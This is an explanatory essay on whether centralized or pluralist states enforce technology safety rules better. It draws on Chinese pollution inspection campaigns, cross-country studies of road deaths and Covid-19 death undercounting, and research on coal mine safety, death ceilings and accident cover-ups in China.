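# Do centralized states enforce technology safety rules better than pluralist ones?

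## What is being compared, and what would count as better enforcement?

Most dangerous technologies come with safety rules. Mine owners must ventilate their tunnels, drug makers must test a medicine before they sell it, airlines must ground aircraft with known defects, and a growing number of governments require AI developers to test their systems. Companies have a reason to break these rules, because compliance costs money now and an accident may never happen. States therefore have to find violations and stop them, and scholars disagree about which kind of state does this better. Some expect better enforcement from a single chain of command, and others from a system that divides power among elected branches, courts and regions and lets a free press watch all of them. China is the centralized state they argue about most, usually in contrast with the United States and Europe.

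In a centralized state, one political hierarchy makes the rules, appoints the officials who enforce them and faces no independent court, legislature or press. In a pluralist state, elected branches, courts and several levels of government share the power to make and enforce rules. Newspapers and interest groups, such as chemical manufacturers' associations or environmental groups, can put pressure on all of them. Countries fit these types to varying degrees. Singapore, for example, has law-based courts but very little electoral competition.

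### Who rules, who inspects, and with what means

"Centralized" can refer to regime type or to administrative structure. Regime type concerns whether voters or only other members of the ruling group can remove the rulers. Administrative structure concerns whether national or local officials do the inspecting. Regulatory capacity, which is separate from both, is the staff, expertise, access, money and legal power that a regulator has for finding and stopping breaches.

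China has a centralized regime but a highly decentralized administration. Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, calls this combination "regionally decentralized authoritarian". The central government controls appointments and promotions, while provinces, cities and counties run most of the economy, provide public services and enforce the law in their own territory. Xu contrasts this with federalism, where voters choose governors and mayors and can dismiss them. Government spending is also decentralized. Chen (2025), in *China to Lift Share of Central Gov't Spending in New Five-Year Plan*, reports that the central government has accounted for only about 14 percent of general budget spending over the past decade. A former Chinese finance minister puts the average national share at 61 percent in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies.

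Britain is close to the reverse. Voters can remove its government, yet the central government did 80.4 percent of public spending in 2023 (OECD, *Revenues and spending by level of government*), and a national body, the Health and Safety Executive, inspects factories. France, also a democracy, posts a centrally appointed prefect to every department. Spending shares reflect pensions and schools more than inspections, but China's local governments have also run inspections. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, describe how city governments funded and managed the environmental bureaus meant to police the cities' own factories. A reform begun in 2016 gradually moved control of those bureaus to the provinces.

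State capacity varies widely among both democracies and autocracies. Dolan, in *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'*, scores countries on an index of state capacity where zero is the world average. Forty-eight liberal or partly liberal democracies average 1.07. Ten autocracies with strong institutions, including Singapore, average 0.66, and the group that contains China and Russia averages 0.29. Fifty-eight weak autocracies average −0.82, and 26 weak democracies, including Brazil and Kenya, average −0.52. Conclusions drawn from comparing China and the United States are therefore a poor guide to Kenya and Venezuela.

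A strong state can also have a weak regulator. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades oversight bodies on independence, legal authority, funding and expertise, and a body can have some of these without the others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had set up an AI safety institute or similar body, none of which had enforcement powers.

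### Five links and one invented factory

Enforcement covers everything between a written rule and changed behaviour. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) divides a regulator's work into five tasks: detecting breaches, developing responses, applying them, assessing the results and modifying the approach. Dividing the process where information or authority changes hands is more useful for comparing political systems. That gives a chain of five links: a rule, detection, reporting upward to someone with the power to act, a sanction, and repetition, so that the firm expects the same treatment next year.

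A hypothetical pesticide factory on the edge of a mid-sized city stores a poisonous gas in refrigerated tanks. It employs three thousand people and pays a tenth of the city's taxes. Engineers think it needs a second cooling system in case the first fails.

A ministry in a centralized state can issue that rule within weeks if the leadership cares about it. If the leadership cares more about pesticide output, nobody outside the hierarchy can force the subject onto the agenda. In a pluralist state, manufacturers can lobby to exempt existing plants and then go to court, so the rule may arrive years late and leave those plants out.

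Suppose the rule exists, but the manager switches off the backup system to save electricity. In the centralized state, the inspector works for the city, and workers who know about it have no independent union or newspaper to turn to. Workers in the pluralist state can phone a reporter, but the agency may be so short of staff that no inspector visits for a decade.

An inspector may find out anyway. In the centralized state, the city's officials gain nothing by telling the ministry, since the news reflects badly on them. It is hard to get someone who acts for you to pursue your aims when they know more than you and want something else. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Every government has it, but the political scientist Shen (2024) argues in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* that autocrats can have it worse, partly because they have so few sources of information besides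 official ones. In the pluralist state, the news may not reach the national agency because a regional agency does not share its files, or because the company settles with an injured worker on condition of silence.

The next step is the sanction. A mayor in the centralized state may tell the bureau to leave the plant alone because the mayor's promotion depends on growth. This is collusion, in which an official tolerates or hides a firm's breaches in return for money, tax revenue or growth. In the pluralist state, the firm's lawyers may wear the agency down until it accepts a token fine, or the agency's director may be lenient in the hope of getting a job in the industry. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees, or a political patron, instead of the public. Collusion and capture overlap, and both occur under either regime.

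Shen and colleagues found that before Beijing began sending inspection teams, Chinese firms that contributed more to their city's industrial output broke pollution standards more often. The published version of *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* adds that these firms also faced fewer penalties. Automatic monitors gave the ministry nearly complete information on the emissions of the firms it tracked, but it could not see how local bureaus responded, because the bureaus reported on their own enforcement and almost nobody checked.

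Repeated enforcement breaks down in a pluralist state when the scandal fades, a new government cuts the inspectorate's budget and the factory goes back to its old practices. In a centralized state it breaks down in a more distinctive way, through campaign-style enforcement, in which short, intense crackdowns ordered by the center replace routine inspection. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes the Chinese pattern as long lax periods, in which regulated firms have strong influence, broken by short bursts of inspections and tough penalties. It also notes that Western law enforcement runs campaigns too.

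Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, measured the effect of one such campaign. Between December 2015 and late 2017, Beijing sent teams to every mainland province for four to five weeks at a time. They punished over 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials to account. Karplus and Wu matched the timing of the visits to frequent sulphur dioxide readings at coal power plants. Concentrations fell by 25 to 27 percent during the visits and were back at their old level about two months after the inspectors left. The relapse suggests that managers had weak incentives to cut pollution, since those who had merely lacked know-how would have kept the improvement. Plants that answered to the central government relapsed fastest, which fits poorly with the common view that the centre means well and the provinces are selfish.

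Shen and colleagues are more hopeful. In their data, the extra violations by powerful firms disappeared after the inspections and did not return, which they attribute to the threat of further visits. The two findings are compatible, because average pollution can climb back to its old level while the gap between influential and ordinary firms stays closed. The threat also took time to become believable, because the government did not announce repeat inspections until the first round had ended.

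### The case for command and the case for openness

The argument for central command is most developed in environmental research, where it is called authoritarian environmentalism. In 2010 the political scientist Mark Beeson argued that environmental damage and population growth would make authoritarian rule in Asia more likely, and that such regimes, "unattractive as they may be", might cope better than some of the region's democracies. The same reasoning applies to technology safety with little adjustment. A safety rule imposes costs on particular firms now for a widely shared benefit later. Firms lobby against it, and voters may resent the higher prices. A leadership that answers to neither can follow its scientific advisers, settle the matter within a few agencies, and move money and people immediately.

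Shen says the argument holds only if the leadership wants the outcome and makes that plain at every level of the hierarchy. By Shen's account, China's leaders took environmental protection seriously only after the Party Congress of 2012. In the decade before, cutting sulphur dioxide was already a key state policy, but local leaders sometimes sacrificed it to goals that mattered more for their promotion.

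The usual source for the concept of authoritarian environmentalism is Gilley (2012), *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change*. Gilley's provisional definition, quoted in Beeson (2017), *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative*, adds a further condition by placing authority in agencies run by "capable and uncorrupt elites". The two sides disagree largely about whether a hierarchy without outside checks can keep its elites capable and uncorrupt. Gilley found that in Chinese climate policy the model was better at producing policies, the first link in the chain, than at producing results.

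The premise that pluralist states are prone to gridlock is also doubtful. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, von Stein (2020) expected checks on the executive to make environmental policy harder to change, but found only limited evidence that they do.

The best-known argument for openness comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India's famines stopped after independence. China, which was in many ways doing better economically, lost nearly 30 million people to famine between 1958 and 1961, and its government kept the policies responsible in place for three years. Sen gives two explanations. First, famines kill millions, but "they do not kill the rulers", and elections and public criticism spread some of the penalty to those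 in charge. Second, a free press gives a government information that its own officials would rather leave out.

Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) challenges the Indian evidence in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, testing Sen's claim against the Bihar famine of 1966–67 and observing that it rests partly on assumptions about human motivation. The argument is also harder to apply to technology. Sen extends it to economic and social disasters in general, but calls famine in many ways the easiest case to analyse. Hunger is visible, it spreads over months, and its victims can say what is wrong with them. A disabled cooling system may harm no one until an accident harms thousands. Before then, even a press that reports suffering well may have little to report unless someone inside the plant talks.

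The two arguments mostly concern different links. Central command ought to help with making rules and imposing heavy sanctions, and openness with detecting violations and reporting them upward. Shen uses an older distinction in political science between "police patrols", in which the government inspects directly, and "fire alarms", in which citizens and interest groups complain. Democracies get fire alarms at little expense to the government, while autocracies have fewer of them and must fund patrols.

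China does have some alarms. Pollution contributed to half of the country's protests with more than 10,000 participants between 2000 and 2013, according to a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences report cited in Xiang and Lo's *Authoritarian Environmentalism 2.0* (2024). The inspection teams that Karplus and Wu studied also opened hotlines and mailboxes for complaints. However, citizens did not complain more about the dirtier plants, and the plants that drew complaints cleaned up more during the visit and relapsed sooner after it. Complaint channels that the state opens for five weeks are a weak substitute for permanent ones.

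### Why the record is hard to read

Counts of accidents, violations and fines are an unreliable way to compare the two kinds of state, because the state being judged often produces the numbers. China's carbon market depends on emissions data that firms submit and local governments verify, and some local governments hired contractors to do the checking. Shen cites a 2022 environment ministry report that some of these contractors had knowingly taken part in fabricating data. Officials have also manipulated death counts. Pluralist states have bad data too, but rival agencies, courts and journalists have more chances to expose it.

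Counts of penalties also mislead because fines can rise when a local government is short of money, as well as when enforcement gets stricter. Shen and colleagues note that many local environmental bureaus were short of money and gained from letting firms pollute and pay. Greitens (2025) describes a nationwide Chinese campaign against "profit-seeking law enforcement", the practice of local authorities exaggerating or inventing fines to cover budget shortfalls.

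Scandals are the hardest evidence to interpret. If newspapers report ten contaminated medicines in one country and none in another in the same year, the first country may have dirtier factories, or it may have better laboratories and a freer press. A scandal shows both that a rule failed to prevent a breach and that someone detected the breach and made it public. To judge enforcement, it helps to know how long the breach lasted before anyone acted, who found it, and whether it happened again.

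Wealth also complicates the comparison, because most of the pluralist states in it are rich and most of the centralized ones are not. Shen argues that whether enforcement effort produces results depends more directly on a country's level of development than on its regime type. Evidence from within China, where the regime is the same everywhere, supports this. In studies that Kostka and Nahm (2017) introduce in *Central–Local Relations*, richer localities responded to pressure from Beijing by regulating pollution better, while enforcement campaigns and minimum fines had little effect in poorer ones.

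Better enforcement means that firms at a similar level of wealth and technology break a given safety rule less often, and that the improvement lasts after inspectors leave. The strongest evidence comes from sources that the officials being judged do not control, such as automatic monitors, foreign regulators' inspections or hospital records.

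## What do comparisons across many countries show?

Studies of a hundred or more countries provide evidence beyond China and the United States. Researchers score each country on how democratic it is, collect data on a safety outcome such as road deaths, and run a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with democracy among countries with similar incomes, populations and other characteristics. The democracy scores measure only regime type, not whether national or local officials do the inspecting.

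### Pollution and road deaths

Von Stein looked at six kinds of environmental damage: emissions of greenhouse gases, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, energy use, use of non-renewable energy, and land without legal protection. Von Stein also tested elections and civil liberties separately, expecting elections to help where citizens want the environment protected. The effect of civil liberties was expected to depend on who holds power in society, since freedom of association protects an oil company's lobbyists as well as campaigners. The data strongly supported both expectations. A single average for "democracy" therefore mixes countries where elections push policy towards protection with countries where they do not. For example, voters in a town that depends on a pesticide plant may well oppose safety inspections.

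Road deaths are closer to technology regulation, because governments reduce them with speed limits, seat-belt laws and vehicle rules. *Road safety determinants* in effect examines whether driving becomes safer after a country becomes a democracy, using data on 138 countries from 1975 to 2009. Its analysis of deaths covers only 99 countries because of missing data. It compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences in climate, terrain or driving habits don't affect the results. It also adjusts for vehicles per kilometre of road, the share of paved roads, income, urbanisation and the share of elderly people.

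Countries had fewer road deaths and injury accidents as they became more democratic. The drop became noticeable about four years after the transition to democracy and was largest in the sixth year. Underreporting is an unlikely explanation, because if autocracies hide road deaths, the recorded number should rise after the transition. However, trade, foreign aid and other things also change during a political transition, and comparing a country with its own past does not rule out their effects. The analysis also had no measure of traffic laws or of how strictly police applied them. Better enforcement could explain the delay of several years, but better ambulances could too.

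### How a bad count reverses a ranking

Covid-19 reached almost every country within months, and at first autocracies reported fewer deaths relative to their populations. Ha and colleagues, in the *Journal of Public Policy*, compared official figures from about 160 countries up to 10 December 2020, before vaccines were available. They split the countries by their rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 100. The freer countries had recorded an average of 166 deaths per million people, and the less free ones 34.

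Ha and colleagues then tested whether strict measures worked better in less free countries. They used a University of Oxford index that scores each government's restrictions, such as school closures and travel bans, from 0 to 100. With each extra point of strictness, recorded deaths rose by about 10 more per million in the freer countries than in the less free ones. Ha and colleagues misread their own equation when they describe the 10 as the average gap between democracies and autocracies. At a strictness of 60, close to the average for both groups, the equation gives the freer countries about 116 more deaths per million and practically the same number of infections. Neither figure isolates the effect of the restrictions, because governments tighten rules when an outbreak gets worse, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this.

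Official death counts are unreliable for comparing countries. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people. In the first, Covid-19 kills 10,000 people and the government counts 9,000 of them. In the second, it kills 14,000, but officials attribute most of these deaths to pneumonia or heart failure and count only 3,500. The second country appears to have done better, with an official death rate of 35 per 100,000 compared with 90 in the first, but its true rate is 140 compared with 100.

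Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, compared Covid-19 deaths in up to 175 countries until September 2021, using democracy ratings from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Official deaths averaged 116 per 100,000 people in the more democratic countries and 39 in the more autocratic ones. Adding the estimated undercount, 51 per 100,000 in the democracies and 152 in the autocracies, raises the totals to about 167 and 191.

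The reversed gap is small. Once Knutsen and Kolvani adjusted for income, age and population, democracy had no clear relationship with estimated true deaths. Its relationship with undercounting was much clearer. Moving from the bottom of the democracy scale to the top was associated with about 150 fewer uncounted deaths per 100,000.

Some undercounting of Covid-19 deaths is innocent. Peru at first counted only people who had tested positive, and it had few tests. When it widened the definition, its toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764. In Belarus, by contrast, the government stopped publishing general mortality figures in June 2020, and an analysis of hacked passport data later put excess deaths at about 14 times the official Covid-19 toll. Shayo and Karlinsky, whose research Gizmodo reported, found that the most accurate counts came from states with "constraints on the government's ability to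 effectively manipulate information". They did not claim that these constraints caused the accuracy, and they noted that some bureaucracies are reluctant to record a death as Covid-19 unless they are certain.

### What excess mortality repairs

Knutsen and Kolvani used excess mortality to estimate the undercount. Excess mortality is the number of people who died of any cause minus the number who would have died in normal times. Suppose 80,000 people die in the second invented country in an ordinary year. If registrars record 94,000 deaths in the pandemic year, the excess is 14,000, whatever causes doctors wrote on the certificates. The measure doesn't depend on how many tests a country ran or how it defined a Covid-19 death. It also makes deaths harder to conceal, because a government has to falsify or withhold the total number.

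Excess deaths calculated from registrations leave out deaths that nobody registers. If the second country registers only half of all deaths, it records 40,000 in an ordinary year and 47,000 in the pandemic year. The excess is then 7,000, or 70 per 100,000, and the first country looks worse again. About a third of all countries register fewer than 90 percent of deaths, and some register fewer than 10 percent.

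Excess mortality also includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, and it can include deaths from a war or an earthquake. Excess mortality falls when a lockdown prevents traffic accidents or other infections. New Zealand and Norway recorded fewer deaths than expected.

Comparing regimes is difficult mainly because many governments publish no usable death totals. The main international collection of death records covers 103 countries and leaves out China, India and most of Africa. *The Economist*, whose estimates Knutsen and Kolvani used, filled the gaps with a machine-learning model that draws on 121 indicators. Several of these are measures of democracy, including V-Dem's ratings of liberal democracy and freedom of expression. Knutsen and Kolvani caution that this could influence their results. If the model has learned from other countries that unfree governments hide deaths,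 it will predict hidden deaths wherever a government is unfree, and a regression using its estimates will then show a link between the two. The evidence of concealment is strongest for countries with independent records, such as Belarus, and weaker for those where the estimate comes mostly from the model.

Using excess deaths has not settled the dispute either. Ha and colleagues report similar results when they replace official deaths with excess deaths for 2020 in 159 countries. The studies may disagree partly because Ha and colleagues tested how deaths varied with the strictness of restrictions, while Knutsen and Kolvani compared total deaths and followed them for nine months longer.

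### Rich democracies and very different autocracies

Democracies tend to be richer than autocracies, which also affects these results. Rich countries have older populations, and Covid-19 is far more dangerous to the old. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study of 177 countries and territories, found that age structure accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in the share of infections that were fatal. Wealth mostly reduces road deaths, through safer vehicles and better emergency care. It can therefore make democracies look worse than autocracies on Covid-19 and better on road safety.

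In Ha and colleagues' data, typical income per head was a little over twice as high in the freer group of countries as in the less free group. Regressions can adjust for income, but the adjustment is limited because there are few rich autocracies outside Singapore and the oil states to compare with the rich democracies.

"Autocracy" also covers states with little in common. Ha and colleagues put every country scoring below 55.8 into one group, so Malaysia, at 50, is grouped with Azerbaijan, at 9. Knutsen and Kolvani's regressions count each country once, which gives Eritrea as much weight as China. Autocracies differ widely in Dolan's scores for state capacity, so an average over all of them is weak evidence of what a capable centralized state can do.

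### Capacity, trust and obedience

Knutsen and Kolvani let the effect of democracy on excess deaths vary with state capacity. Their main measure of capacity is an expert rating of whether officials do their jobs rigorously and impartially, rescaled so that Libya scores 0 and Denmark 1. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000, after adjusting for income and age. Among states scoring below about 0.2 (roughly Egypt's level), more democratic countries had somewhat more deaths. Between 0.2 and 0.6, democracy made no detectable difference. Above 0.6, around the level of Mexico and Poland, more democratic countries had fewer deaths. A quite different index of state capacity produced a similar pattern.

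The same analysis gives little support to the case for central command, which depends on capable hierarchies doing well. Among the least democratic countries, higher capacity had no detectable effect. This result calls for caution because few countries combine strong capacity with almost no democracy, so the estimate for states like China relies heavily on a handful of cases. The capacity measure also rates how impartial and law-abiding officials are, which is closer to the rule of law than to the power to close a city overnight.

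Bollyky and colleagues seem at first to find the opposite about capacity. Using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) that correct for undercounting, they calculated infections per head and deaths per infection from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted for factors such as altitude, season, age and income, then tested 28 national characteristics one at a time. Countries with high scores for pandemic preparedness did no better than others, and hospital beds and health spending showed no benefit either. Democracy also had no significant relationship with infections or with deaths per infection, according to IHME's *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022).

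Countries with less corrupt governments did have fewer infections, and so did countries where people trusted the government or one another. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by about 13 percent, and raising trust in other people to Denmark's level would have cut them by about 40 percent. Among middle-income and rich countries, vaccination rates were also higher where trust was higher and corruption lower.

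The two sets of findings are compatible because a regulator can have a full staff and a good manual and still not penalize a factory that breaks the rules. Preparedness and hospital indices mostly measure resources such as plans, laboratories and beds. Knutsen and Kolvani's rating of officials is closer to Bollyky and colleagues' measure of corruption, because both concern how officials behave.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Some of the surveys date from the pandemic, so governments may have gained trust by handling it well. People in repressive states may also say they trust the government because that is the safer answer. Average confidence in government in Ha and colleagues' data was 46 out of 100 in the less free countries and 30 in the freer ones. Ha and colleagues found no sign that trust changed how restrictions related to infections or deaths. Bollyky and colleagues could not explain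 about 61 percent of the variation in infection rates.

Travel restrictions give a more direct view of whether rules changed behaviour, because Google published daily figures on people's movements from the phones of users who had agreed to share their location. Together with the Oxford strictness scores for 111 countries in the spring of 2020, these figures show that autocracies tightened restrictions about 17 percent more than democracies for the same growth in infections. But under equally strict rules, people in democracies cut their travel by about 20 percent more. Part of that difference may reflect voluntary caution rather than enforcement. The gap remained after adjusting for state capacity, but the adjustment used the armed forces' share of the labour force, a crude measure of a state's ability to run a lockdown. Google did not publish these figures for mainland China, so the result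 does not cover the best-known lockdown.

These studies give little support to the idea that centralized states keep people safer, and only conditional support to the idea that democracies do. Regime type predicts whether a government reports deaths honestly much better than it predicts how many people die. Impartial, uncorrupt officials appear to matter more than regime type for the number of deaths, and democracy seems to add to their effect in states that already have them. Trust may matter too, but the evidence for it is weaker. The road data are the main sign that a change of regime by itself makes a country safer, and the benefit took years to appear.

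## Why do central safety orders fail in the provinces? The evidence from coal mines

Coal mining is the industry in which researchers have most closely studied how Chinese officials handle safety orders, largely because so many miners died. In 2007, China mined 41 percent of the world's coal and lost at least 3,598 miners. The United States mined 19 percent and lost 34, which made Chinese mining nearly 50 times as deadly per ton.

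Jia and Nie, in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), attribute part of the death toll in China's coal mines to collusion between mines and the officials who supervised them. Their 2011 working paper, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, tests this idea on two reforms. The first moved control of the largest state mines from Beijing to the provinces, and the second returned part of that control to Beijing.

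### Handing the mines down and taking inspection back

China's 94 "key" state mines produced 48 percent of its coal in 2003. The Ministry of Coal Industry in Beijing managed and supervised them until March 1998, when the central government handed both jobs to the provinces in the hope that the mines would stop losing money and become profitable. Taxes from the mines then went to the provincial governments. In February 2001 the central government created a national coal mine safety agency and took back supervision, but it left management with the provinces. The political regime stayed the same throughout, so the reforms show what happens when only the administrative structure changes.

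Jia and Nie describe the choice facing a provincial official with a simple model. A mine can work safely at high cost, or cheaply and dangerously if the official allows it. Leaving out the costs of arranging the deal, the official allows it when

T + b > m × p × R,

where T is the extra tax revenue the province keeps, b is the bribe, p is the chance that dangerous mining causes an accident, m is the chance that Beijing detects the accident, and R is what the official's future career is worth. Suppose that dangerous mining brings in 3 million yuan of extra tax and a bribe of 1 million. If the chance of an accident is 10 percent, the chance of detection is 50 percent and the career is worth 50 million, the official risks an expected loss of only 2.5 million and gains 4 million. If the chance of detection rises to 90 percent, the expected loss is 4.5 million and the deal no longer pays.

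Giving the provinces a larger share of the mines' taxes raises T. Personal ties also matter, because bribes are illegal, so both sides have to trust each other. Newspapers raise m.

Jia and Nie tested these predictions on 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005, measuring safety by deaths per million tons of coal. The rate averaged about 2.5 over the period and was higher by roughly half that average in the three decentralized years. More production does not explain the rise, because provinces with higher output tended to have lower death rates. Hidden deaths are also an unlikely explanation, because provinces could hide deaths more easily when they supervised the mines themselves, which would make the decentralized years look safer than they were.

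Other changes in China between 1998 and 2000 could also explain differences between periods. The evidence on personal ties is stronger because it compares provinces within the same years. Each province has a vice-governor in charge of workplace safety, and Jia and Nie traced the careers of all 71 who held the post. About 43 percent were natives of the province they served. In the decentralized years, provinces with a native in the post had about 4 more deaths per million tons than the others, a gap larger than the average rate of 3.3 for those years. There was no detectable gap before 1998 or after 2000. The result held when Jia and Nie dropped Zhejiang's exceptionally high figure for 1998, and when they compared each vice-governor only with their own record. However, the sample has only 22 provinces, and one reasonable way of calculating the margin of error makes the main results only weakly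 significant.

The evidence on the press is weaker. Provinces that published more newspapers per person had lower death rates, which fits the idea that even a state-owned press helps Beijing watch its officials. But the link was no longer statistically significant when Jia and Nie compared years under the same vice-governor, and they call the finding very preliminary. Newspaper numbers may also reflect other differences between provinces, such as education levels.

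The study supports central inspection, which democracies such as Britain also use. China's version was incomplete because the new agency's local branches still relied on local governments for funding.

### A yearly budget for deaths

Beijing then tried to change what local officials wanted. In January 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered safety targets at every level of government. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) describes this system.

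The central government first set a target for reducing accidental deaths nationwide, which was 2.5 percent for 2004. It then gave each province a yearly maximum for all accidental deaths, called a death ceiling, and separate ceilings for categories such as coal mining, railways, fires and road traffic. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the national work safety regulator published the counts beside the ceilings in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. From 2005, provinces divided their ceilings among their cities.

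Some provinces also adopted a "no safety, no promotion" rule, which made a local official's promotion depend on staying under the local ceiling. Guangdong was the first, in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provincial governments had such a rule by June 2015. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman gives the example of a provincial leader with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths, who is not harmed by reaching 1,300 but probably loses any hope of promotion at 1,301.

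Until then, promotions had depended largely on economic growth. The ceilings meant that deaths also hurt officials' careers. Beijing did not have to observe what officials did in each mine, but it did have to trust the death count. Chan and Gao, in *The China Quarterly* in 2012, credited the system with encouraging local officials to comply with central safety targets.

Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8 percent a year. Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio above 1 meant the province had exceeded its ceiling. In every category of death, the year-end ratios bunched just under 1 and dropped off sharply above it. If accidents alone decided the totals, about as many provinces would have finished slightly above 1 as slightly below it. Figures for the first three quarters showed no such drop in any category except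 coal, where many provinces were already close to their full-year ceiling by the end of September. The year-end drop was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide or relabel.

Officials could adjust the count of road deaths, for example, which made up nearly 80 percent of the deaths under the overall ceiling. According to a Chinese press report that Fisman and Wang cite, a crash victim's death counted as a road death only if it occurred within seven days, and later deaths were classified as natural. As the death count approached the ceiling, officials had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week. The rules for counting workplace deaths were also open to interpretation. In 2007 the regulator had to clarify, in a note without legal force, that deaths at unlicensed firms counted.

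The starting figures were also implausible. China reported about half as many road deaths per person as the United States in 2005, and practically the same workplace death rate, although it was far poorer.

Provinces without "no safety, no promotion" rules exceeded their ceilings on deaths 19 percent of the time. The rules lowered that rate by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Among provinces that stayed under their ceilings, the rules made almost no difference to how far under they were. Officials seem to have concentrated on getting under the ceiling. They also had a reason not to go far below it, because Beijing based each year's ceiling on the previous year's reported deaths, so a very low count led to a tougher target. Fisman and Wang suggest that the rules may have helped city and provincial officials collude on the death counts, since both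 now wanted the same result.

Without reliable data on industrial output or safety spending, Fisman and Wang cannot say how much of the 45 percent was real. Officials may have made workplaces much safer and then adjusted the last few deaths to get under the ceiling, or they may have only adjusted the numbers. In the interview, Fisman says, "We are not claiming that deaths went unreported." He and Wang claim that officials found some way to fudge the numbers. They add that the program may have satisfied Beijing even if safety did not improve, because a government worried about public anger may be content with falling published deaths.

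Shi and Xi (2016), in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy*, offer some evidence that officials made real efforts. Chinese city leaders compete for promotion with leaders of other cities in the same province, so they should respond when those cities become safer. They have no such reason to respond to equally close cities across the provincial border, even though those cities may sell coal in the same market. In 151 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011, deaths moved with those in nearby cities of the same province but not with those in nearby cities of other provinces. The link was stronger after the central government tightened its mine safety rules in 2005 and when a National Party Congress was approaching. It also held without data from the fourth quarter, when manipulation was most likely.

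Provincial crackdowns could produce the same pattern by reducing deaths in all of a province's cities at once. Shi and Xi reject this explanation because the link between cities disappeared within two quarters, and they expect a real policy change to last longer. But a crackdown's effect can fade just as quickly, as it did at the power plants that Karplus and Wu studied. The officials whose efforts are being measured also supply the city figures.

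### Safer mines and hidden bodies

Official figures for coal mines improved even faster than those for accidents in general. Deaths per million tons fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019, while output grew by more than 5 percent a year. Tim Wright, a specialist on the Chinese coal industry, argued in *The China Quarterly* in 2022 that the improvement was real. Wright put the fall in the death rate at about 94 percent over a decade and linked it to mine closures.

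Closing small mines can explain a large improvement in safety even if officials inspect no more honestly than before. Small mines run by townships and villages reportedly killed almost ten times as many workers per ton as large state mines, and they produced about 35 percent of China's coal in 2003. If every other mine had been as safe as a large state mine, moving all of that output to large mines would have cut the national death rate by about three quarters. A closed mine also stays safe without an honest inspector, as long as nobody reopens it. Local governments and mine owners resisted the closures, but the number of small mines still fell considerably.

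Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, give reasons to distrust the official figures. They searched accident investigation reports, court judgments and Chinese news archives, and found 180 cases of hidden coal mine accidents or understated tolls, involving 1,053 deaths. Small mines accounted for 72 percent of the cases, but large mines accounted for 19 percent, and 68 percent of all cases happened at fully licensed mines.

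In 85 percent of the cases, those responsible tried to hide the whole accident. In the other 27, they reported it but lowered the number of deaths, usually by just enough to change who would investigate. County governments investigate accidents with fewer than 3 deaths, and the investigation moves to a higher level of government at 3, 10 and 30 deaths, ending with the State Council. In all but two of the 27 cases, the false count moved the investigation down exactly one level. In March 2013 an explosion at the state-owned Babao mine in Jilin province killed 36 workers, and the original report listed 29. In 2017 a mine in Hunan reported nine deaths from a gas explosion that had killed ten.

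Hiding a death often requires the victim's family to cooperate. After an accident killed three workers at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan for each victim, about twice the national compensation standard. The families received 1 million immediately, with another 200,000 due if the secret lasted a month and the final 100,000 after five months. They agreed and declared that the men had died of a stomach disease.

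Yang and colleagues found that local officials were clearly involved in 17 percent of the cases, but in four of the five accidents that killed 30 or more people. The reporting system may have encouraged their involvement, since a large accident also threatens the careers of officials higher up. In 2008, after an explosion at the Lijiawa mine in Hebei killed 34 miners and a rescuer, mine officials moved the bodies, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan. The accident stayed secret for 85 days. Prosecutors later charged 10 journalists and 48 officials with taking bribes, so a province's newspapers could help hide an accident as well as expose it.

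Only 27 percent of the accidents came to light within two days, when rescuers have the best chance of finding survivors. If nobody reports an accident, the state's emergency teams do not come, so concealment can cause more deaths. One accident that killed 24 workers in Henan in 2009 stayed hidden for more than three years. In the 80 cases with an official investigation report, the authorities fined the company in 84 percent and sent individuals to the courts in 61 percent, but closed the mine or suspended its work in only 11 percent. Yang and colleagues call these penalties lenient. The court referrals suggest that some managers did face serious consequences, though only after someone had exposed the accident.

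The 180 cases cannot show how common cover-ups were, because successful ones are missing from the data. The number of cases also rises after 2010 partly because court records became available only from 2013. The exposed deaths are too few to overturn the official trend, since 1,053 deaths over nearly two decades is less than a third of the toll the authorities acknowledged for 2007 alone.

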